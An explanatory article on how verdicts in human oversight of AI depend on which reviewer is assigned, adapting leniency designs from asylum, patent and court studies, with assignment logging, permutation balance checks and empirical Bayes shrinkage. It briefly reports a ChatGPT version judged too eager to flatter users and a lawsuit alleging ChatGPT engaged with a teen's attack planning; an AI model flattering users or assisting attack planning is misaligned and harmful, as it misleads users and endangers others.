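# How much AI oversight verdicts depend on the reviewer assigned, and how to measure it

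## Why the choice of reviewer can decide a verdict

Human oversight of artificial intelligence consists largely of people reading one case at a time and giving a verdict on it. A case may be a chatbot's answer, the transcript of an attempted attack on a model, or a report that a system did harm. In the simplest arrangement, the person giving the verdict, called the reviewer, either flags the case as a problem or clears it. Two careful reviewers with the same instructions will sometimes disagree, and then the verdict depends on which of them was assigned the case. Economists and legal scholars have measured this dependence among judges, patent examiners and asylum officers, who also decide many similar cases. Their main tool is the leniency design, a study that uses random or near-random assignment of cases to learn from the differences between reviewers.

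### Who reviews AI, and what hangs on it

FlowingData's *Manual removal of harmful text to train AI models* (2023) reports that a Kenyan outsourcing company began labelling tens of thousands of short passages for OpenAI in November 2021. The labels marked violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, and were meant to train a detector that would be built into ChatGPT to filter such text before users saw it. If the labellers are too strict or too lenient, the detector will tend to make the same mistake for every user.

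Staff also rate whole models before release. OpenAI's Model Behavior team ran what the company calls a "vibe check" on a version of ChatGPT labelled HH, and found it too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going. The company gave more weight to performance metrics than to the team's verdict, as Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recounts.

Other reviewers judge the results of red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They read each transcript and decide whether the attack worked, and the share of successful attacks is used to measure the model's safety. Testing in general matters because a company that catches bad behaviour ahead of time can avoid using a dangerous model, as sjadler (2025), who led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, explains in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* A reviewer who clears half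 the transcripts that a colleague would flag will report half the success rate for the same model, making it look twice as safe.

Incident reviewers handle cases where something has gone wrong or seems about to. OpenAI has a team that reviews conversations in which its systems detect a user planning to harm others. The team can ban the account, and the company may go to the police if a reviewer finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that the team is tiny and cannot keep up with the volume.

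British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California, alleging that the company flagged ChatGPT conversations linked to the deadly school shooting in Tumbler Ridge and failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). A complaint covered in EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) also alleges that two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police were refused. OpenAI says its reviewers did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting law enforcement. If the complaint is right, people looking at the same account reached opposite verdicts, and whether the police were told depended on whose verdict counted.

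A single case like this cannot show how much the choice of reviewer matters in general. Measuring that requires many cases, many reviewers and some assurance that the reviewers were given similar cases.

### What random assignment adds

Suppose one reviewer flags 30% of cases and another flags 15%. The first reviewer may simply have had worse cases. But if a company randomly assigns 4,000 suspicious conversations, 2,000 to each reviewer, both will get nearly the same proportion of real threats, jokes and research for novels. Apart from a small amount of chance variation, the gap of 15 percentage points must then come from the reviewers.

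A reviewer's strictness is the share of comparable cases the reviewer flags, and leniency is the share the reviewer clears. In the example, the two reviewers have strictness of 30% and 15%, and leniency of 70% and 85%. These figures don't show which reviewer is right. The stricter one may be catching threats that the other misses, or may be wrongly closing novelists' accounts.

Asylum cases let researchers apply this reasoning on a large scale. To win asylum in the United States, applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution at home on grounds such as religion or political opinion. The official must decide both whether the applicant's story is true and whether it would qualify if it were. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined how much those decisions depended on the official. It covered 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years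 and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years, along with two levels of appeal.

The comparison is fair because of how cases were assigned. Clerks in each regional asylum office assigned applications to officers at random. Administrators in the immigration courts spread the workload evenly among judges without regard to the merits of a case, except in a low single-digit percentage of cases, such as those of unaccompanied minors.

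Different cities attract different applicants, so the three scholars compared officials with colleagues in the same office. They also kept to countries that produced at least 500 claims in a year and had a national grant rate of at least 30%, which left out nationalities whose applicants nearly always lose. In their sharpest comparisons they held nationality constant as well, and looked only at judges with at least 50 such cases. The gaps remained enormous:

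| Court and applicants | A strict judge granted | A lenient judge granted | Court average | Judges more than 50% off the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% | 50% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% | 45% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% | 28% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% | 14% |

If the two Miami judges had really seen the same mix, they would have disagreed on at least 83 of every 100 Colombian cases.

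The last column uses the three scholars' own definition of an outlier, which is an official whose grant rate is more than 50% above or below the office average. They considered this standard tolerant, and it mostly is, but it works unevenly. In New York, where the average was 67%, a judge would have needed a grant rate above 100% to be an outlier for leniency, so even the judge who granted 96% of Albanian claims did not count as one. The band is much narrower in an office with a low average, which makes the standard a poor way to compare a generous office with a strict one.

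The comparison works better between offices with similar averages. Two regional asylum offices, which the government identified only by letter, granted 35% and 38% of claims from the selected countries. In the first office 6% of officers were outliers, and in the second 35% were. Some offices had little disagreement, so asylum work does not have to produce wide disagreement. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues thought that training, supervision and quality checks might explain why some offices were consistent, but they did not test this.

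One officer in another region decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none. The office's average grant rate for Chinese applicants was 15%, so a typical colleague would have granted about 41.

Differences between applicants are unlikely to explain the gaps, because random assignment spreads every kind of case across the judges of a court. Having a lawyer mattered a great deal, for example. Immigration judges granted asylum to 45.6% of applicants with lawyers and 16.3% of those without. But random assignment spreads the applicants with lawyers across the judges, along with every other relevant fact about a case, including facts that no database records.

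The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to separate differences between judges from differences between their cases by statistical adjustment. In GAO's *Asylum* (2016), analysts held constant factors such as the judge's experience and whether the applicant had dependents. A representative applicant's estimated chance of being granted asylum still varied between judges by 47 percentage points for people who had come forward on their own, and by 57 points for people who first claimed asylum in front of a judge. The analysts could not adjust for the merits of each claim because the courts' database did not record them. Random assignment's great advantage over adjustment is that it balances the merits without anyone having to record them.

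### The newer asylum figures

The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research project at Syracuse University, has published denial rates for individual immigration judges since 2006. In TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), which covers the six fiscal years to September 2024, the widest gap is in San Francisco, where the most lenient of 50 judges denied 1.3% of asylum claims and the strictest denied 91.6%. Denial rates among New York's 79 judges ranged from 3.2% to 92.6%. The gap was only 2.1 percentage points in Batavia, New York, where the two judges denied 80.0% and 82.1%.

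TRAC leaves out judges with fewer than 100 decisions to limit the effect of luck. By a rough calculation, if all 50 San Francisco judges had the same underlying denial rate of 50% and had each decided only 100 cases, luck alone would put a little over 20 percentage points between the highest and lowest recorded rates. The real gap was 90 points, much larger than luck would produce.

Apart from luck, judges' results may differ because they hear a different mix of cases. TRAC points out, for example, that some judges now work on specialised dockets. The courts say that they assign cases at random, and comparisons between judges are reliable only to the extent that they do.

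San Francisco was an extreme court, but large gaps were common. TRAC's earlier analysis, *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, used six years of records to compare the most lenient and the strictest judge in each of 48 courts. The median gap that asylum seekers faced was 56.8 points.

San Francisco still had the widest gap between judges in TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), with grant rates ranging from 4.8% to 97.1%. The court closed on 1 May 2026 with two judges left, down from 21 in January 2025 (Newsday, 2026). The administration had fired some of the others, and the rest had retired or resigned. One of the fired judges, Jeremiah Johnson, believes that the government targeted him because he granted asylum in 89% of his cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues had warned against disciplining judges on the basis of such figures alone. They wrote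 that a judge far from the average may be the accurate one, and that an unusual rate is a reason to look more closely at the judge's work.

TRAC's newest release, *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (31 August 2026), extends the judge-by-judge series to June 2026, when judges denied 94.1% of claims. New appointments explain only part of the rise. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the start, by an average of 33 percentage points.

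Anyone who borrows this method needs cases from the same period as well as the same court for a fair comparison, because strictness can change a lot in a few years. A judge who heard most cases in 2021 and one who heard most in 2026 may have very different six-year rates even if they would have ruled alike on the same day. Judges also have little room to differ when nearly every claim fails, so the gaps between them may shrink without any verdict becoming more accurate.

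### From a range to a spread

The gap between the strictest and the most lenient reviewer is a rather poor measure of how much verdicts depend on the reviewer. It depends on only two people, and it tends to grow with the size of the group, since a larger group is more likely to include someone unusual. TRAC found larger gaps in larger courts for this reason, but size does not explain everything. El Paso's gap was 66 points and Tucson's was 16, though each court had five judges.

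The standard deviation is calculated from every reviewer's flag rate. If five reviewers flag 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of their cases, their average is 20%, and they lie 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10 points from it. The variance is the average of the squared distances, here 50. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 7 points and can be read as a reviewer's typical distance from the average.

Some of those 7 points will be due to chance. If five identical reviewers each had a true strictness of 20% and each decided 100 cases, their recorded rates would have a standard deviation of around 4 points. We want to measure the reviewer spread, which is the standard deviation of true strictness after removing chance variation.

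The verdict depends on the choice of reviewer only in marginal cases, which some reviewers would flag and others would clear. Every reviewer will flag a detailed plan for a massacre and clear a request for a soup recipe. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, call the marginal cases "close calls" and observe that experts who agree in many situations still disagree systematically about them.

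These disagreements cause problems, but economists mostly study them as a way to find out how a verdict affects the people it concerns. This works because chance sends some marginal cases to a strict reviewer and others to a lenient one, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns some patients to a treatment. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues explain the method with two patent examiners and a coin flip, and it also applies to the 4,000 suspicious conversations.

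Say that a flag closes the user's account. The strict reviewer closes 600 accounts and the lenient one 300. A month later, 440 of the strict reviewer's 2,000 users have made another dangerous request, against 500 of the lenient reviewer's. The 300 extra closures went with 60 fewer repeat attempts, or one fewer for every five. In rates:

effect of a flag = (22% − 25%) / (30% − 15%) = −0.20

Comparing flagged users directly with cleared users would be misleading, because reviewers flag users who are more dangerous to begin with. The ratio avoids this problem as long as reviewers affect what users do later only through the verdict. If the strict reviewer also sent stern letters to the users they cleared, the calculation would count the letters' effect as an effect of the closures. The ratio also estimates the effect of closing an account only for marginal cases, not for users whom both reviewers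 would have flagged.

The asylum studies raise three practical questions for an organisation that relies on human verdicts about AI. How much do its verdicts vary with the reviewer, after accounting for chance? How does that variation affect the reliability of anything based on the verdicts, such as a safety score or a decision to call the police? What can the organisation do about it? For asylum, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues called for better training and more independent review on appeal, but declined to recommend quotas that would force officials towards the average.

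## Recording assignments and checking that they are random

The asylum comparisons needed random assignment and a record of who decided each case. An organisation that reviews AI outputs can arrange both, but it has to do so in advance, because nobody will remember months later which reviewers were on duty when a transcript arrived.

### What to log

For every case, a review queue should record the following:

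| Entry | Why an analyst needs it |
|---|---|
| Everyone who could have received the case | Only reviewers who were eligible for the same cases at the same time are comparable |
| Who received it first, and when | The first assignment is the step that may be random |
| The queue and the routing rule, with its version | Cases routed under different rules belong in separate comparisons |
| Every skip, transfer and escalation | Without these, the last reviewer to touch a case seems to have drawn it |
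| Facts known beforehand, such as an automatic filter's score | They allow a check that reviewers received similar cases |
| Any AI recommendation, and whether the reviewer saw it before deciding | Two reviewers may differ because they saw different advice |
| The verdict, its time and any later change | Strictness drifts, and a supervisor may overrule the original verdict |

Each reviewer also needs a permanent code. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found one US patent examiner whose name was spelled twenty different ways on issued patents. They had to obtain years of staff directories and match the names partly by hand. They also had to choose which examiner to credit with each decision, because a junior examiner does most of the work on an application and a senior one signs off on it, and they chose the junior. If a contractor drafts a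 red-team verdict and a manager approves it, the log should record both codes.

### How assignment stops being random

Most queues send some cases to particular reviewers for good reasons. Someone who reads Portuguese gets the Portuguese conversations, and a chemist gets the transcripts about nerve agents. The chemist will probably flag more cases than colleagues because those transcripts are more often dangerous.

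Shifts cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. The World Bank's *Judge leniency IV designs* gives the example of bail hearings after drink-driving arrests, which tend to happen in the evenings and at weekends. A judge who often works then will see more drunk drivers than one who doesn't.

Suppose 40% of the conversations that arrive at night deserve a flag, compared with 20% of those that arrive during the day. Two equally strict reviewers flag exactly the conversations that deserve it. One gets 80% of their cases from the night and flags 36% of cases overall. The other gets 80% from the day and flags 24%. This 12-point gap disappears when we compare the reviewers separately on night cases and day cases.

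The usual fix is therefore to compare reviewers only with colleagues who drew from the same queue in the same period, a combination called a cell. This controls for language, expertise and shifts, as long as at least two reviewers worked in the cell. If one chemist reads the whole nerve-agent queue, no amount of data from that queue will show whether the chemist is strict. Similarly, a single judge handles Miami's weekday bail hearings, so Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, used only weekend hearings, which a group of judges takes in turn.

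Cells don't help when reviewers choose which cases to review within them. The instructions for *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways of having lawyers rate documents, let participants click "Skip Task" if they feel uncomfortable, for example because the task falls outside their practice area. This is sensible, but a reviewer who skips every ambiguous case ends up judging a different mix of cases from a colleague who doesn't.

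If skips are logged, the analyst can partly correct for them by counting each case under the reviewer who first received it, even if someone else decided it. The first assignment was random, so the comparison is fair again. However, it now measures the effect of sending a case to a particular reviewer, which will usually vary less than the reviewers' own strictness if many cases change hands. This correction doesn't work if reviewers pick their cases from an open list, because there is no first assignment.

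Escalated cases need to be analyzed separately, because a senior reviewer who sees only the cases that puzzled everyone else will have an unusual flag rate however strict or lenient they are. It is best to treat "escalate" as a third possible verdict by the first reviewer, and to compare senior reviewers only with each other, on escalated cases randomly assigned among them.

### The patent office as a model

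The US patent office's system for assigning applications is imperfect, but researchers can still use it. The office sends each application to an art unit, a team of examiners who specialise in one technology, and a supervisor there chooses the examiner. Lemley and Sampat asked roughly two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors how supervisors chose. Within a technical subclass, most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. The central office gives out these numbers in sequence, so neither applicants nor supervisors can steer an application to a favourite examiner. A minority of supervisors gave the oldest waiting application to whichever examiner had just finished one. Fast examiners got more applications under this rule, but nobody chose which applications they got.

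An AI review queue could use either rule. The second is safe only if reviewers can't see which case is next, because otherwise they could delay until an easy one came up.

Researchers who rely on these interviews usually compare examiners within the same art unit and year, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues do in their reanalysis of what patents are worth to startups. In *Patent Examiner Specialization*, Righi and Simcoe (2018) used 2.7 million applications to test whether assignment is random within those groups. For each subclass with more than 20 applications in an art unit in a given year, they tested whether the applications were distributed randomly across examiners. If they were, about 1% of these tests would reject randomness at the 1% significance level, but 27.5% did. The share was 58.6% in chemical and materials engineering, where assignment was far from random, and 2.2% in computer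 architecture and software, where it was close to random.

Narrower comparisons reduced the problem but did not remove it. A patent family is the group of related filings for the same invention, often in several countries, and its size is a rough sign of the invention's value. In mechanical engineering, family size differed significantly between examiners in 34.0% of the art units and years that Righi and Simcoe tested, and in 12.3% after they held the subclass constant. Even within a subclass, two applications with similar wording were more likely than others to go to the same examiner.

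The economists Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams, who have used the method themselves, replied on the patent-law blog Written Description (2017). They agreed that formal tests of random assignment usually fail, but argued that the method can work without random assignment as long as assignment is unrelated to how the applications would have turned out anyway. For example, one examiner may get all of a unit's polymer applications without getting the best ones.

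Righi and Simcoe accept that this may hold in a particular study, but they want researchers to argue for it each time. Their results give some reason to worry, because examiners who specialised more granted fewer patents. The grant rate was 3 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of specialisation. Specialists may be stricter because they know where to look for earlier inventions, or their technologies may attract weaker applications. Researchers can't separate the two explanations without random assignment within the specialty, and the same ambiguity will arise in an AI queue with specialist reviewers.

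Narrowing the cells until assignment looks random can exclude most cases and still not establish that assignment was random. *How Eviction Court Governs* (2026) tried narrower cells with the hearing calendars of Philadelphia's eviction judges. They made the judges' cases more alike, but cells based on the day of assignment left only 28.6% of eligible cases usable, with an average of 3.4 judges in each usable cell. The study still advised caution about treating the judges as randomly assigned.

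Routing rules also change. In October 2020 the patent office switched to an algorithm that matches each application with the kinds of applications an examiner has handled before. Some examiners complained of getting work they weren't qualified for, and the office paused the change in August 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Improve Oversight and Implementation of Patent Classification and Routing* (2023). The USPTO manual *Routing and Docketing of Applications* (2022) describes an automated system that also takes each examiner's workload into account. Examiners can challenge a classification, which may send the application to someone else. Lemley and Sampat's interviews predate these changes, so they are weak evidence about applications that the algorithm routed.

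### The balance check

A balance check tests whether reviewers received similar cases. It uses features fixed before assignment, such as the automatic filter's score, the language, the length of the conversation and whether a user or a detector reported it. If assignment within a cell is random, the average filter score should be about the same for every reviewer.

The check for random assignment must use features that reviewers cannot alter. In Righi and Simcoe's data, 68.5% of granted patents changed their main subclass during examination. Righi and Simcoe therefore used the earlier classification, because the final one is partly the examiner's work. Similarly, a severity label that reviewers can edit will differ between reviewers even when the queue is random.

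Some imbalance will always arise by chance, and a permutation test measures how much to expect. For example, suppose a cell contains six cases. Reviewer A receives cases with filter scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.7, and reviewer B receives cases with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, an average of 0.4. There are 20 ways to assign three of the six cases to each reviewer, and 4 of them produce a gap of at least 0.3 in either direction. Chance would therefore produce a gap this large 20% of the time, so the gap is no reason to suspect the assignment.

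With thousands of cases, a computer does the dealing:

1. Group the cases into cells with the same queue, period and pool of eligible reviewers.
2. Subtract the cell's average filter score from each case's score, then average the results for each reviewer.
3. Calculate how much these averages vary across reviewers, for example by their standard deviation.
4. Shuffle the reviewers' names among the cases within each cell, so that everyone keeps the same number of cases, and calculate the variation again.
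5. Repeat the shuffle 999 times and count how often the shuffled records vary at least as much as the real one.

The p-value is that count plus one, divided by 1,000. If 12 shuffles vary as much as the real record, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 1.3%, and someone should find out how the cases were really assigned.

The shuffle has to assign cases the way the queue does. In Miami, every defendant in a weekend shift went before the same judge, so an analyst should shuffle whole shifts. Cases that arrive together tend to be similar, and shuffling them one by one would make random assignment look non-random.

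Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2012), in *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, ran a test much like this one on 34,227 felony cases and 70 judges in Cook County, Illinois. They replaced each case with a random one from the same month, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the variation between judges in the real and simulated records. Neither the share of African American defendants (p = 0.26) nor the share of men (p = 0.57) varied between judges more than chance would explain.

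The textbook alternative is the F-test, which divides the variation between reviewers by the variation among each reviewer's own cases and compares the result with a standard distribution. Abrams and colleagues give two reasons why that distribution is wrong for records like theirs. Judges have to be compared within short periods, so each judge has few cases per period. Many features are also yes-or-no facts with one answer much more common than the other, which is far from the bell curve the test assumes. When the researchers ran the F-test on 1,000 sets of records with no real imbalance, it reported imbalances too often.

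Adding reviewers doesn't fix this if each still has only a few cases, and Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn that the default F-test isn't valid with many examiners. The average judge in São Paulo's small claims courts had only 10 cases in the data, so *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) used simulated reassignment within each court instead.

If an analyst tests ten unrelated features separately at the 5% level, at least one will fail about 40% of the time even when the queue is perfectly random. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) describes a way to test all the features together. The analyst fits a statistical model that uses them to predict which judge's calendar a case went to, then checks whether it predicts better on the real records than on shuffled ones. For nine judge calendars in an earlier study of reoffending, the p-value was 0.115, which is no clear sign of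 imbalance.

Some imbalances matter more than others. Chyn and colleagues distinguish between testing whether a feature differs across reviewers at all and testing whether stricter reviewers received different cases. The second test is better at catching imbalances related to reviewers' strictness, though it can miss others. In their Miami data, defendants' characteristics helped predict who would be released, but together they did not predict whether a defendant would get a lenient judge.

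A trivial imbalance between reviewers' piles can be statistically significant in a very large queue, so the size of the imbalance matters too. One way to judge it is to use the features fixed before assignment to predict what share of each reviewer's pile a typical colleague would flag. If the predictions range from 29% to 31% while the actual flag rates range from 15% to 30%, the recorded differences between the piles are far too small to explain the differences in flag rates.

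A queue can pass all these checks and still have an imbalance in something nobody recorded. Lemley and Sampat looked for one in American patent applications by using an outside verdict, the European Patent Office's decision on the same application. More experienced American examiners still granted more patents after Lemley and Sampat accounted for the European decision. An AI company could similarly ask an independent panel to judge a random sample of each reviewer's cases.

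### Existing rotation or a deliberate draw

Many organisations already rotate their reviewers, and using their existing records requires only analysis. Chyn and colleagues got 91,282 cases and 146 judges from Miami's weekend rota. The analyst must still show that the rota was unrelated to the content of the cases. Assigning reviewers by whole shifts also provides less information than the number of cases suggests. If each shift has 20 cases and the verdicts within a shift have a correlation of 0.05, then 400 cases provide only about as much information as 205 independent ones.

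Deliberate randomisation avoids most of these arguments. In Cook County, clerks remove cases with murder or sex-crime charges, then type each remaining new case number into a computer, which randomly picks one of the judges currently hearing cases. One of the three economists spent several days at the courthouse watching this process. An AI company could similarly send urgent threats and highly technical transcripts straight to the right person, and have a computer choose at random among qualified reviewers for everything else. A company that finds even this impractical could randomise a tenth of its cases and route the rest as before.

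How many cases this takes depends on the precision needed. For a reviewer with a flag rate of p over n independently assigned cases, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a reviewer flags 30% of cases, a company can estimate that rate to within about 9 percentage points from 100 cases and about 4.5 points from 400. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The margin for the difference between two reviewers' rates is about 1.4 times as wide, or about 6.4 points with 400 cases each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 35%, a company would need about 1,400 cases from each reviewer.

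A team with a busy queue can reach these numbers. A team of 20 reviewers needs 8,000 random assignments to reach 400 each. If the team handles 2,000 cases a day and assigns a tenth of them at random, that takes 40 days. A small incident team may never handle enough cases, and would learn more from double review.

### What AI organisations have published

No one appears to have published a leniency study of a working AI review queue. Chyn and colleagues count at least 136 studies that use the method on other subjects, such as bail, bankruptcy, foster care and medical diagnosis.

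Some public datasets of AI ratings give each rater an anonymous code, which is enough to compare raters who scored the same items. A leniency study of a queue also needs records of who else could have received each case, which routing rule applied and who skipped the case. No AI developer, data-labelling firm or platform is known to have published a log with those records. A public log may exist that no one has studied, and companies may compare their reviewers privately.

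To reduce the privacy risk, a company could leave out the conversations and the reviewers' names, and release only codes for the reviewers and cells, the assignment history, the filter scores and the verdicts. Outsiders could still check the balance of the filter scores and compare the reviewers' flag rates.

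## Estimating how much reviewers differ in strictness

Random assignment makes reviewers' flag rates comparable, but luck still raises some rates and lowers others, so the recorded rates on a team usually vary more than its reviewers' true strictness does.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) shows how large this effect can be among US federal judges. The researchers compared the average prison sentences given by judges in the same office, who received cases at random. In 1986–87, the recorded averages of two judges typically differed by 31% of the office's mean sentence. When the researchers gave each judge a random set of the office's sentences, so that no real differences remained, the gap was still 24%. Using a statistical model to separate luck from real differences, they estimated the true gap at about 17%, or 4.9 months in prison.

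### Subtracting the effect of luck

A reviewer's recorded flag rate is their true strictness plus luck. If assignment is random, luck averages out at zero and has no connection with how strict the reviewer is. The variances of two unconnected quantities add up, so:

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

true variance = observed variance − average sampling variance

The sampling variance is how much one reviewer's flag rate would vary across many fresh sets of cases. If a flag counts as 1 and a clearance as 0, a reviewer who flags a share p of cases has an average verdict of p. A flag lies 1 − p from that average and a clearance lies p from it. The average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent verdicts divides this by n, so the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n.

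Suppose twenty reviewers each decide 100 randomly assigned cases. They flag 30% on average, and their individual flag rates have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed variance | 0.08² | 0.0064 |
| Average sampling variance | 0.30 × 0.70 / 100 | 0.0021 |
| True variance | 0.0064 − 0.0021 | 0.0043 |
| Reviewer spread | √0.0043 | 0.066, or 6.6 points |

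Chance accounts for a third of the observed variance. If the same rates had come from only 25 cases per reviewer, the sampling variance would be 0.0084, which is more than the observed variance, so the estimate of the true variance would be negative. An analyst would then report a spread of zero. The reviewers might still differ, but 25 cases each would be too few to detect the difference.

Requiring a minimum caseload is a cruder protection against luck. With TRAC's minimum of 100 decisions and an average rate of 30%, luck alone still gives judges' rates a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. The ranges that GAO published included judges with as few as 20 decisions, which raises that standard deviation to about 10 points.

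The formula is for queues that assign cases one by one. If the queue assigns whole shifts, Chyn and colleagues advise calculating the uncertainty by shift. Suppose each reviewer's 100 cases came in five shifts of 20, and verdicts within a shift were correlated at 0.05. The sampling variance would nearly double to 0.0041, and the estimated reviewer spread would fall from 6.6 points to 4.8.

Estimates from small teams need another adjustment. In simulations by Anderson and colleagues, the ordinary standard deviation averaged only 56% of the true spread for two judges and 80% for four. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) corrects the variance by dividing the sum of squared distances from the mean by one less than the number of units.

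Even data from twenty reviewers gives only a rough estimate of how much reviewers in general differ in strictness. If true strictness follows a bell curve, the 95% range for the spread in the example runs from about 4 to 11 points. A company that wants to know how much future recruits will differ mainly needs data on more reviewers, but more cases from each reviewer are enough if it only cares about its current twenty.

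Subtracting luck leaves in any differences between reviewers' cases, so the balance check has to come first. Walters gives an example from 46 middle schools in Boston, where pupils are not assigned to schools at random. After adjusting for pupils' earlier test scores and backgrounds and subtracting luck, he found that only about 16% of the variance in schools' average maths scores came from the schools' own effects. The rest came from differences between their pupils.

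### The best estimate for one reviewer

Suppose one of the twenty reviewers flagged 46 of their 100 cases. Their true strictness could be 40%, if their cases were worse than usual, or 52%, if their cases were milder. In a team with an average of 30% and a spread of 6.6 points, reviewers near 40% are far more common than reviewers near 52%, so the recorded 46% probably overstates this reviewer's strictness.

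Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each recorded rate towards the team's average. Statisticians call the method empirical Bayes, because it combines a reviewer's own record with a prior expectation, and it estimates that expectation from the whole team's data. The weight on the reviewer's own record is the share of variance that is real:

weight = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance) = 0.0043 / 0.0064 = 0.67

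best estimate = 30% + 0.67 × (46% − 30%) = 41%

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points, so the reviewer's true strictness probably lies between 33% and 48%. More cases put more weight on the reviewer's own record:

| Reviewer's record | Recorded rate | Weight on own record | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 flags in 25 cases | 52% | 0.34 | 37% |
| 46 flags in 100 cases | 46% | 0.67 | 41% |
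| 184 flags in 400 cases | 46% | 0.89 | 44% |

A ranking by recorded rates would put the reviewer with 25 cases at the top, although that reviewer is probably the least strict of the three. Reviewers with few cases tend to fill both ends of such a ranking because their rates vary most by chance. A ranking can also be wrong when caseloads are equal. If one reviewer flags 46 of 100 cases and another flags 40, there is about a 22% chance that the second is actually stricter.

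These probabilities are more useful than a rank when a company is deciding whether to act. Suppose it is concerned about reviewers whose true strictness is above 40%. The reviewer who flagged 46 of 100 cases has about a 58% chance of being one of them. Walters considers a similar decision, a school district's choice of which schools to reform or close. His rule is to act if the probability is at least 1/(1 + c), where c is how many times worse it is to wrongly leave a school alone than to wrongly act.

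If wrongly dismissing a reviewer is four times as bad as wrongly keeping one, c is 0.25, and the company should be at least 80% sure that the reviewer is very strict before dismissing them. Checking some of the reviewer's verdicts unnecessarily does much less harm. If missing a very strict reviewer is twice as bad as an unnecessary check, c is 2, and a probability of 33% is enough to justify checking. The company should therefore check this reviewer's work but not dismiss them.

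Shrinkage cuts the average squared error by a third in this team. It tends to improve the estimates for the roughly nine in ten reviewers whose true strictness is within about 10 points of the average, but it puts the others too close to the average. For example, a reviewer whose true strictness was 46% would get an estimate of 41% on average. Walters accepts that someone who cares about one particular unit (here, a reviewer) and worries about the worst case might reasonably prefer the unshrunk estimate.

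The method can also go wrong if strictness is related to caseload. For example, flagging a case may take longer than clearing it, so strict reviewers may get through fewer cases. Shrinkage would then pull their estimates most strongly towards an average that is too low for them. Walters suggests checking whether the estimates are related to their standard errors, and including any relationship in the model.

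Another refinement is to shrink each estimate towards the average of similar units. Walters found that charter schools in Boston, which are publicly funded but run outside the school district, raised maths scores more than the district's own schools did. Shrinking each school towards the average for its type reduced total squared error by 47%, compared with 36% when he used one average for all schools. A company could use separate averages for contractors and employees. But two reviewers with identical records would then get different estimates because of who employs them, which would be hard to defend at a disciplinary hearing.

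Calculating the spread in reviewer strictness from shrunken estimates gives too low a figure, because those estimates are too close together. Across the twenty reviewers, the standard deviation is 8 points for the recorded rates, 6.6 for true strictness and 5.4 for the shrunken estimates.

Shrunken estimates are also the wrong choice for testing whether something else, such as experience, makes reviewers stricter, because shrinkage weakens the relationship. Walters shows that recorded rates give the right answer on average in that test. In a test of whether strictness affects something else, such as user complaints, chance variation in the recorded rates weakens the relationship, and Walters shows that shrinkage can correct this. *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression* (2025) disputes how often that correction works, and adjusts for the measurement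 error directly in its own analysis of patent examiners.

### Why 2% and 17 points can both be right

The twenty reviewers account for only 2% of the variance in verdicts, yet replacing a lenient reviewer with a strict one raises the chance of a flag by 17 percentage points. Both figures correctly describe the same differences between reviewers, but the first makes those differences seem much smaller.

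The 2% is the true variance between reviewers divided by the variance of single verdicts. With a 30% flag rate, single verdicts have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, and 0.0043 / 0.21 is about 2%. Most of the variance comes from differences between cases, since some are obviously dangerous and many are obviously harmless.

The 17-point gap is between a reviewer at the 10th percentile of strictness, who flags about 22% of cases, and one at the 90th percentile, who flags about 38%. In a bell curve, these percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, and with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, the gap is 2.56 × 6.6, or about 17 points.

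The first figure is so small because it is the square of a ratio. The standard deviation is 6.6 points for reviewers and 46 points for single verdicts, so the ratio is 14%, and its square is 2%.

Researchers disagreed about how much it matters that federal judges explained only a small share of the variation in sentences. Abigail Payne emphasised how small the share was. Paul Hofer, Kevin Blackwell and Barry Ruback put it at 2.3% in 1984–85 and 1.1% in 1994–95. Anderson and colleagues agreed that it was small but thought the differences between judges could still matter. They noted that education also explains only a small part of the variation in wages, even though average wages differ a lot between education levels.

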